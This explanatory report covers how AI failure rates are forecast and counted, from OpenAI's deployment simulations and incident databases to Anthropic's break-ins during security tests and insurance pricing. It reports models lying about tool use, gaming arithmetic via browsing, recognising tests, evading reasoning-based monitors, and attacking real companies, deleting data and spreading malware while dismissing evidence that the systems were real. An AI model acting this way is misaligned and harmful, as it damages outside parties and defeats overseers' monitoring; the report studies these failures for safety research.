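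The defender can also respond, for example by blocking an account after several suspicious requests. So if the imaginary firm's agent began to read incoming email, the firm would need to know how many attempts an outsider could make before somebody noticed. A per-attempt benchmark rate does not include that number.

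## Forecast failure rates compared with what happened after release

The most direct way to check whether a test predicts failures in use is to write down a forecast, release the model and count the failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation starts with real conversations between users and an older model. The researchers keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. A grader checks the replies for a fixed list of failures, and the share of replies with a given failure is the forecast rate for that failure. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real conversations. Because the old conversations are a random sample, they contain each kind of request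 about as often as ordinary use does, unlike a benchmark of difficult cases.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. All were "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they reply. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast failure rates in 20 categories. Eleven concern unsafe content or conversations, such as harassment or help with self-harm. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task.

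The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The main results exclude ChatGPT Enterprise, use through OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they are mainly evidence about chat.

The grader was another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking. It graded the replies for both the forecast and the outcome, so comparing the two cannot reveal failures it always misses. A flagged reply may also have harmed nobody, so it isn't the same as an incident.

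### What the researchers fixed in advance

On 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, the researchers registered their forecasts, categories, statistical tests and measurement period (7 to 21 days after release). They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. They first looked the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

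Williams and colleagues compared simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first used each failure's rate with GPT-5.2 as the forecast for GPT-5.4. The second used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For nine content categories, the researchers fitted a line relating earlier models' scores on these prompts to their failure rates in use, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates.

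If a forecast gives a failure the probability p, and the grader flags K of N real replies, the forecast's score is:

−[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better. The researchers averaged the scores over the categories and calculated the probability that chance would favour simulation by at least the observed margin if the two forecasts were equally good. The table shows these probabilities (p-values) for each version of the analysis.

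| Version | Simulation against no change | Simulation against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers made two corrections after seeing the outcomes, and both weakened the case for simulation. One fixed a mistake in the forecasts from difficult prompts. The other fixed a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was.

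### How the forecasts turned out

Simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across nine content categories and three changes of model, the real rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecast for GPT-5.4, and simulation was right in all four. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where none of the models failed any prompts. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, little better than chance.

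Forecasting the actual rates was harder. The table gives some of the results, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
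| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 simulation-based forecasts for three models, predicted and actual failure rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of 1.5-fold. Both figures are less impressive when compared with the results of assuming that rates stay the same. Some failures are always much more common than others, so last year's rates also correlate well with this year's. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change, and both methods have a median error of about 1.5-fold. The largest error is about 21-fold for simulation and fivefold for assuming no change.

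In the preregistered main test, simulation did not beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). It scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. That average depended largely on three categories, with simulation doing far better on lying about tools and far worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

In calculator hacking, a failure that first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the failure rate would fall by a factor of about six with GPT-5.4, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how reliable the current method is.

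They point out that simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It was closer than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows beforehand which categories will change that much, and picking them afterwards favours simulation, because the assumption of no change is then wrong by at least 1.5-fold in every case. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% success rate at predicting the direction of change but not the failed comparison with the assumption of no change.

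Simulation came closer than the difficult prompts to the failure rate observed after release in six of nine categories. The p-value of 0.047 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers do not count it as confirmation because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

They also looked for failures outside their 20 categories. An automated audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but they ran it later, when they already knew about the problem. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. They conclude that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. This bound assumes that the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times, so it is looser than the 3/n bound, which assumes that one case is enough. The only evidence that the audit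 is this sensitive is that it detected calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

Known failures can also be too rare to measure. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages, or five per million. The imaginary firm's original estimate of permanent data loss, 2.5 per million tasks, is below that.

### An unfaithful test environment

A forecast can go wrong because users ask the new model for different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own users' conversations. The requests were then the right ones, so any remaining difference from the real rate came from the environment (apart from chance). The whole error is the product of two ratios:

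forecast / actual = (forecast / replay of its own conversations) × (replay of its own conversations / actual)

The first ratio measures the effect of changed requests, and the second measures the effect of the environment. These effects can partly cancel out. If changed requests made a forecast too high by a factor of two and the environment made it too low by a factor of four, the forecast would end up too low by a factor of two.

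The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this.

That is encouraging, because a developer can repair its own test software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. However, GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 by only a few months, and people used both for much the same things. Williams and colleagues warn that forecasts may be less accurate for a new model with substantially new abilities or tools. Even for a single model, failure rates varied from week to week, often by more than they changed between successive models. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this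 variation. The researchers think they should have replayed only the most recent conversations.

A faulty test environment distorts a comparison between two models less if it affects both in the same way. Suppose the imaginary firm replays last year's 120,000 tasks on a copy of its system before it accepts a new version of its agent. The current version issued 60 wrong destructive commands in real use but issues only 30 on the copy, which lacks some confusing old credentials. The new version issues 45 on the copy, 1.5 times as many as the current version, which suggests 90 a year in real use. With the original failure rates for the reviewer and the backup, expected permanent losses would rise from 0.3 to 0.45 a year. Comparing the new version's 45 on the copy with the current version's 60 in real use would instead make the new version look like an improvement.

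Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of change by comparing two simulations, but they did not correct their rate forecasts for the simulation's error on GPT-5.2. For harassment, the simulation gave GPT-5.2 a rate of 37.6, while the actual rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast in the same proportion gives about 54, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the published forecast of 36.5. Across all nine content categories, though, this correction reduces the typical error only from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold.

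### Whether models recognise the replay as a test

Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, so Williams and colleagues checked in three ways whether GPT-5.2 recognised the replays as tests. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it took the conversation to be a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor searched for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how somebody might grade or oversee the model.

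| Material | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
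| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

Replayed conversations were close to real ones on every measure, while traditional tests were easy to spot. The copy of GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The first column shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which is different from whether it thinks about being tested while working. GPT-5.2 could identify almost every AIME question as a test, but it reasoned about grading or oversight on fewer than 2% of them.

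Surprisingly, the replays had slightly lower rates than real use. A reply to a forum post about the study, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, suggests this is because failing tools and other surprises make models suspect a test. If so, the lower rate may result from an environment that is too tidy.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chatbot conversations. A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, and the results depend on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses in a separate experiment, which used about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI employees.

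The simulator could see what happened in the original session and run commands on a copy of the code from that time. It could also look up past responses from similar tools and read, but not change, information from network services. A judge, also a language model, then compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it had all of them.

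A convincing simulation can still produce the wrong failure rate, so the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own sessions. It showed misaligned behaviour at roughly the same rates as in the real sessions. This is good evidence that the simulated environment does not greatly distort the rates, but it does not test a forecast for a new model. The researchers forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but did not report whether the forecast was correct.

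OpenAI has kept using the method. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, forecast that 0.056% of the model's replies in ChatGPT would break the harassment policy before other safeguards took effect. It also described the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports findings that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, many of them from simulation.

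OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. It flagged Astra on 34 tasks (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol on 73 (0.135%).

There are reasons to doubt that Astra would misbehave half as often in real use. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. By this measure, the replays were much less realistic than the chat study. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model showed such awareness, but this awareness may not always appear in a model's written reasoning. The monitor also relied on written reasoning, and the same report finds that Astra's reasoning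 reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, so some of the apparent improvement could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

The original sessions came from several different models, so OpenAI puts more weight on the judge, which picked Astra's simulated session as the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI also reports almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated use. It presents the result as evidence about its own internal use, not as a measure of safety for outside customers.

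OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 and Astra forecasts when it released the models, before there were outcomes to compare them with. It appears to be the only developer that has published a check of this method against its own users' conversations.

### Public conversations from 2023 and 2024

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of one million chats. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish the conversations. A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these chats, then compared the failure rates in 19 categories with the rates in recent private data.

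The old WildChat conversations were still useful for forecasting. Forecasts based on them had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of those rates. In the main study's comparison, which used three of the models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often 64% of the time. With WildChat, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the real rate, although no model in the original chats could have done it.

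Sheahan and Carroll report forecast errors about 37 times larger in the six categories they consider closest to agent work than in the other categories. The six are calculator hacking, lying about tools, fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty, misreporting finished work and promising to work in the background. The 37-fold figure cannot describe a typical forecast, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, was 3.6-fold. A few extreme errors may account for it. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, so they offer few chances for failures that develop over a long task. The real rates came from ChatGPT, so the study didn't test whether old chats can predict the failures of a coding agent such as Codex.

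Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because it is hard to tell that a model hid its doubts without seeing that it had any.

Public chats make it possible to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 look for any behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes situations, and the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. This may be because ordinary chats reveal something about how a model behaves when more is at stake, or because common faults, such as making things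 up, largely determine both rankings. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured models trained under OpenAI's policies. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. Without failure rates from the other companies' real users, the agreement shows only that the two tests rank models similarly.

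## Incident counts from deployed agents

OpenAI could check its forecasts because it can grade a sample of its users' real conversations. Outsiders have no comparable record of what AI agents do at the companies that use them, so they depend on failures that somebody notices and reports. To turn those reports into a rate, an analyst needs a definition of an incident, a way to detect them and a measure of exposure.

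### How definition and detection change the rate

Suppose 1,000 firms run agents like the imaginary firm's and give them a total of 120 million tasks a year. The agents would run 6,000 wrong destructive commands, based on the original figures. The firms restore their data after 5,700 of these commands and lose it permanently after the other 300. If journalists report one permanent loss in 100 and none of the outages, the public record will contain three incidents.

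| What the analyst counts | Incidents | Rate per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong destructive commands that ran | 6,000 | 50 |
| Permanent losses | 300 | 2.5 |
| Permanent losses in the press | 3 | 0.025 |

Each rate is right for what it counts, but the highest is 2,000 times the lowest.

Changes in detection can also create a false trend. Journalists could easily report a smaller share of data losses once deleted databases stop being news. If the agents lose data just as often the next year but journalists report only one loss in 500, the rate based on press reports will fall by 80%.

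### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of harm, or near harm, from AI in use. It relies on news coverage and submitted reports. By mid-November 2026, its entry numbers had reached 1,828.

Few of the entries concern agents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 entries that editors added between May and July 2026 and put 11 in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Not all 11 involve agents. In one, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite commands to stop, but in another, a group allegedly used Google's Gemini to build phishing websites, which is misuse of AI as a tool.

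Earlier editions of the roundup cover 101 new entries for August to October 2025, 108 for November to January and 109 for February to April. Atherton warns against reading the jump to 148 as a rise in harm. Some of the new entries came from working through older reports. At least 15, equal to more than a third of the increase, concern fake or manipulated media in Kosovo, where Atherton had deliberately searched local coverage.

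The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is more than ten times larger, with about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. Its software finds and classifies events in the news. A "hazard" need not involve any harm, or even a particular AI system. One entry from 2 December records Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction, and OECD's *Studies Warn of Security and Transparency Risks in AI Agents* (2026) reports research findings. But OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry covering more than 300 reported incidents. The total could therefore greatly overstate or understate the number of harmful events.

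The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This corrects for the growth in coverage, but the number of news articles doesn't measure exposure. For example, the share would fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices, even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

Those 300 incidents came from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the observatory logged almost twice as many cases in July 2026 as in June. The observatory finds cases in users' posts on X, so the count depends on how many people use AI, how often it misbehaves and how readily users post about it. In late July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed serious break-ins by their models, which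 may have prompted more people to post.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies reports from the AI Incident Database, so it can't independently confirm that database's totals. It tags 51% of the incidents as intentional, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. The severity ratings are also uncertain. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two people independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models matched or exceeded this low level of agreement when compared with the pair's final ratings.

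It can also be hard to establish which AI was involved and what it did. In entry 1,828, agents run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch named no models in its report because it had not verified which ones took part. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that public reports leave out sensitive material, such as an agent's reasoning or browser history, that would help explain an incident.

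### An index of incidents and use

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to create an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile travelled. The analysis comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in whether agents look insurable.

The company combined four series to measure incidents: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and one series each from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published figures on matters such as content moderation and banned accounts. To measure use, it combined the number of ChatGPT users, the number of Gemini users, messages sent to ChatGPT, tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and business spending on access to models. It counted spending twice to give businesses more weight. The company scaled the series to start at 1 in 2023, where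 it had data for that year, and averaged them, so the result shows a trend rather than an absolute rate.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the use index 19.26:

3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196

Incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and use by roughly 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use appeared to fall by about 80% in two years.

To test this result, the company recalculated the ratio without each series in turn. The table shows the extremes.

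| Series left out | Ratio in 2025 (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.196 |
| ChatGPT users | 0.112 |
| AI Incident Database | 0.309 |

It then left out two series at a time. Across both tests, the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. In the exception, which left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, the ratio rose sharply. Trout and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing data, because the remaining figures, from OpenAI and Anthropic, barely cover 2023. The explanation is reasonable, but it also means nobody can confirm the two-year decline from the companies' own figures.

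These tests show that the result doesn't depend on any single series, but they can't reveal a bias that affects all the main series. If public reporting grows more slowly than use, the ratio will fall even if the AI is no safer. Editors can process only so many reports, and the AI Incident Database gained just over 100 entries a quarter for three quarters in a row while use grew rapidly. Press attention pushes the count up, but Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has a much larger effect.

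The incidents are also too varied to measure how agents behave. They include banned accounts, reports of child abuse material and lawsuits, some over the use of copyrighted work to train models. These have little to do with how often an agent fails at a task. Most of the usage series measure consumer use, so agents could become more dangerous without the index showing it.

Suppose there were 100 units of use in 2023, one of them by agents, and agent and non-agent use both averaged one incident per unit. By 2025 there are 2,000 units, 100 of them by agents. Agents now cause two incidents per unit, or 200 in total, and the other 1,900 units cause another 200. The overall rate has fallen by 80%, from 1 incident per unit to 0.2 (400 / 2,000), while the agents' rate has doubled.

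Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They call the analysis descriptive, because three annual points are too few to establish a statistical trend, and say that the result does not indicate the absolute level of risk. They also think that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, which an index of counts would miss. Their examples range from a refund policy that an airline's chatbot invented to lawsuits over deaths.

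The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement than the composite ratio, which fell by more than half per year on average. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation measure grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of the two fell only to 87.5% of its starting value. OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, which would hide a larger improvement in the AI. But even if detection had stayed the same, these moderation figures would not give a failure rate for agents, because they mostly reflect what users do with a chatbot.

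### Counts from developers' own records

A developer can count failures that never reach the press, because it keeps records of its models' work and knows how many records it has. But OpenAI counted misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra in simulated coding tasks, and its rates from real use are for chat.

Anthropic has published counts of break-ins that its models carried out at real organisations during security tests. It began looking for them after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and reached live systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, which took place in six test runs. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment with a fourth incident and the results of a much wider search.

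| Search | Runs with a break-in | Records searched | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: security tests | 6 | 141,006 runs | 43 |
| September: security tests, other tests, training and other logs | 7 | about 481 million transcripts | 0.015 |

The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, almost entirely because of their denominators. The first search covered runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, while the wider search included a lot of work in which no model had any reason to attack anything. The best denominator for predicting break-ins would be the number of runs in which the connection was open and the model had a reason to look beyond its assigned target. Dividing all seven runs by 141,006 would be a mistake because the fourth incident came from transcripts that the first search had missed.

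That first search used an AI agent to look through the records. For the second, Anthropic scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The second search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the search works, but unknown ones may be harder to find.

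The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. The earliest incident dates from January, so a public database would have had no record of it for more than six months, and might never have had one.

The count also depends on which incidents qualify. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic does not include the case in its count of four.

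Four of the seven runs involved the same model, test and victim, so it makes more sense to count incidents than runs. If the four incidents were independent, the 95% range for the expected number of incidents would be about 1 to 10. But all four happened in tests from the same outside company, and the same kind of misconfiguration made them possible, so they are closer to repeated results of one mistake than to a random sample of agents' work.

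### How the break-ins happened

In each test, a model had to break into a fictional organisation's system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The instructions also did not say which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic had left off the cybersecurity safeguards that come with its released models, as it normally does when measuring what a model can do.

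The models then found real systems, saw evidence that they were real, and discounted it or its importance:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In four runs it attacked the company, and it downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It broke into an unrelated company's system, then realised its mistake and stopped.
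- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. It published malicious software in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic has not studied that case as closely.

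In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been misinformed, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its view, and it now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

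Several experiments support the new explanation, at least for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, without the rest of the session, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by written reasoning that clearly treated the evidence as real. The model could recognise the evidence, but rarely did so while working on the task.

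Anthropic also replayed parts of the session with stronger evidence that the target was real. At the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about as often as before. It stopped using its original route in every replay only when it was told unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

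A reminder about which systems were in scope worked well only if it was recent. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. A safety instruction at the start of a session lasting many hours may therefore have much less effect than a short test suggests.

These experiments are limited because other language models graded many of the results and an edited replay cannot fully reproduce the original session. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, though it has signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

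### What the path adds to the count

The count shows that several models can break into real systems during a badly isolated test, and that the developer and the victims may not notice for months. To estimate how likely a break-in is elsewhere, which the count does not show, an analyst has to estimate separately how often the dangerous conditions arise and what the model does when they arise.

Anthropic provides some evidence about the second part. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The rate of 43 break-ins per million runs is far lower, but it includes all the runs in which the conditions never arose.

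If the 80% applied to every model in the first search, six harmful runs would imply that the conditions arose in only seven or eight of the 141,006 runs. If they had arisen in one run in 100, the same behaviour would have produced more than 1,100 harmful runs. Somebody whose test environments were less well isolated would therefore have little reason to be reassured by the low rate.

The 80% figure should also be interpreted cautiously. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, and Anthropic does not know how similarly they would behave on real systems.

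The path also shows which safeguards could have helped. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, whichever model was running. Replacing Mythos 5 with a model that misbehaved 30% of the time instead of 80% would have cut the risk by a little over 60%. Monitors also help, but they can repeat the model's mistakes. When Anthropic later tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied closely, those that read the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on that reasoning and treated the environment as simulated. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

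A detailed account of one event can still lead to overconfidence. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the research model, the most recent of the three, had decided to stop its attack. When Anthropic later replayed parts of that session, the model continued the attack in most of the replays, so it may have stopped by chance the first time.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, though this is a judgement rather than a measured rate. An agent in ordinary use can also have false information about the environment it is working in. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had been working in a test environment, and the imaginary firm's agent could connect to the live database while its instructions describe a test copy.

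The firm can measure its own rate for this case and should use that instead of Anthropic's 80%. Suppose it sets up an isolated duplicate of its live database, tells the agent that the duplicate is a disposable test copy, and finds that the agent ignores contrary evidence and deletes data in 60 of 200 trials. Suppose also that, in the firm's logs, real instructions wrongly describe the live database as a test copy twice a year. That would add 2 × 0.3, or 0.6, wrong deletions a year. If the reviewer believes the same description and approves them all, and the backup fails 5% of the time, the firm should expect another 0.03 permanent losses a year, a tenth of its original estimate.

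## How insurers price agent risk

An insurer that covers the imaginary firm has to set a price before it knows what damage the agent will cause. It starts with the average loss it expects to pay, then adds charges for its own costs, for uncertainty in the estimate and for the chance that many customers will claim at once. Insurers can estimate the average loss for cars and houses from many years of claims, but they have very few claims for AI agents, so they are looking at other evidence, including tests, logs of agents' actions and models of how a disaster could unfold.

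### From expected loss to premium

The basic calculation is:

expected loss = frequency × severity × exposure

Suppose each permanent data loss costs the firm $400,000. Its original estimate was 2.5 losses per million tasks, and its agent does 120,000 tasks a year:

0.0000025 × $400,000 × 120,000 = $120,000 a year

That is $1 a task. A policy usually leaves the customer to pay the first part of each loss (the deductible) and caps what the insurer pays (the limit). With a deductible of $50,000, the insurer expects to pay 0.3 × $350,000, or $105,000 a year. If it adds 20% for uncertainty and correlated losses, and 30% of the premium goes on expenses and profit, the premium is:

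$105,000 × 1.2 / 0.7 = $180,000

Any error in the loss frequency makes the premium wrong too. If the agent's credentials reach the backup in 20% of cases, the firm should expect 1.44 losses a year, and the same calculation gives a premium of $864,000.

Trout and colleagues propose a formula of this kind for agents, with further multipliers for the system's design and the customer's industry. Insurers often use a customer's revenue or size as a stand-in for exposure. Trout and colleagues would instead measure how much the customer uses AI, because a firm with one internal tool for summarising documents may have the same revenue as a firm with many AI customer-service agents.

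### Blending a client's record with its class

A client with few losses may be careful or just lucky. Actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, deal with this by credibility weighting, which blends the client's own loss rate with the average for similar clients:

blended rate = Z × client's rate + (1 − Z) × class rate

Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the client's exposure and k is a constant that the actuary estimates for the class. A client whose exposure equals k gets a weight of one half.

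Suppose a class of clients averages 2 losses per million tasks. One client has had 3 losses in 500,000 tasks, or 6 per million, and k is 1.5 million. Then Z is 500,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.25, and the blended rate is:

0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3 per million

The client's record is three times as bad as the average, but its rate rises by only half.

The value of k depends on how much the underlying loss rates of clients in a class differ. In the simplest version, each client has losses at random but at a steady underlying rate, and k is the class rate divided by the variance of those rates. A k of 1.5 million means that the rates have a standard deviation of about 1.2 per million. If the class mixed careful firms with reckless ones and the standard deviation was 4 per million, k would be only 125,000, Z would rise to 0.8, and the client's blended rate would rise to 5.2 per million.

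Nguyen, in an essay on climate risk, calls credibility theory and similar tools fundamentally backward-looking because they assume the future will resemble a weighted average of the past. That is a serious problem for agents. The imaginary firm would need more than four years to complete 500,000 tasks, and the vendor would probably replace the model several times in that period. If only the latest 100,000 tasks used the current model and the actuary ignored the rest, Z would fall to about 0.06, and the client would pay close to the class rate however bad its history was. The class rate would also be out of date because it comes from other clients' use of older models.

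### Why agents are hard to price

Insurers have few claims to work with, partly because they can't always tell which claims involve AI. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was "silent", meaning that it sat in policies for cyberattacks, professional errors or general liability that never mention AI. Li, an actuary, gives hypothetical examples in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. A claim might fall under a cyber policy if an agent leaks login details, or under cover for professional errors if it sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person. Li adds that agents leave a thin audit trail and behave unpredictably, so it can be hard to establish what happened after a loss.

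Agents also change faster than insurers can collect claims data. Trout and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the length of the tasks agents can complete unaided was doubling about every four months. At that pace, an agent could complete tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy.

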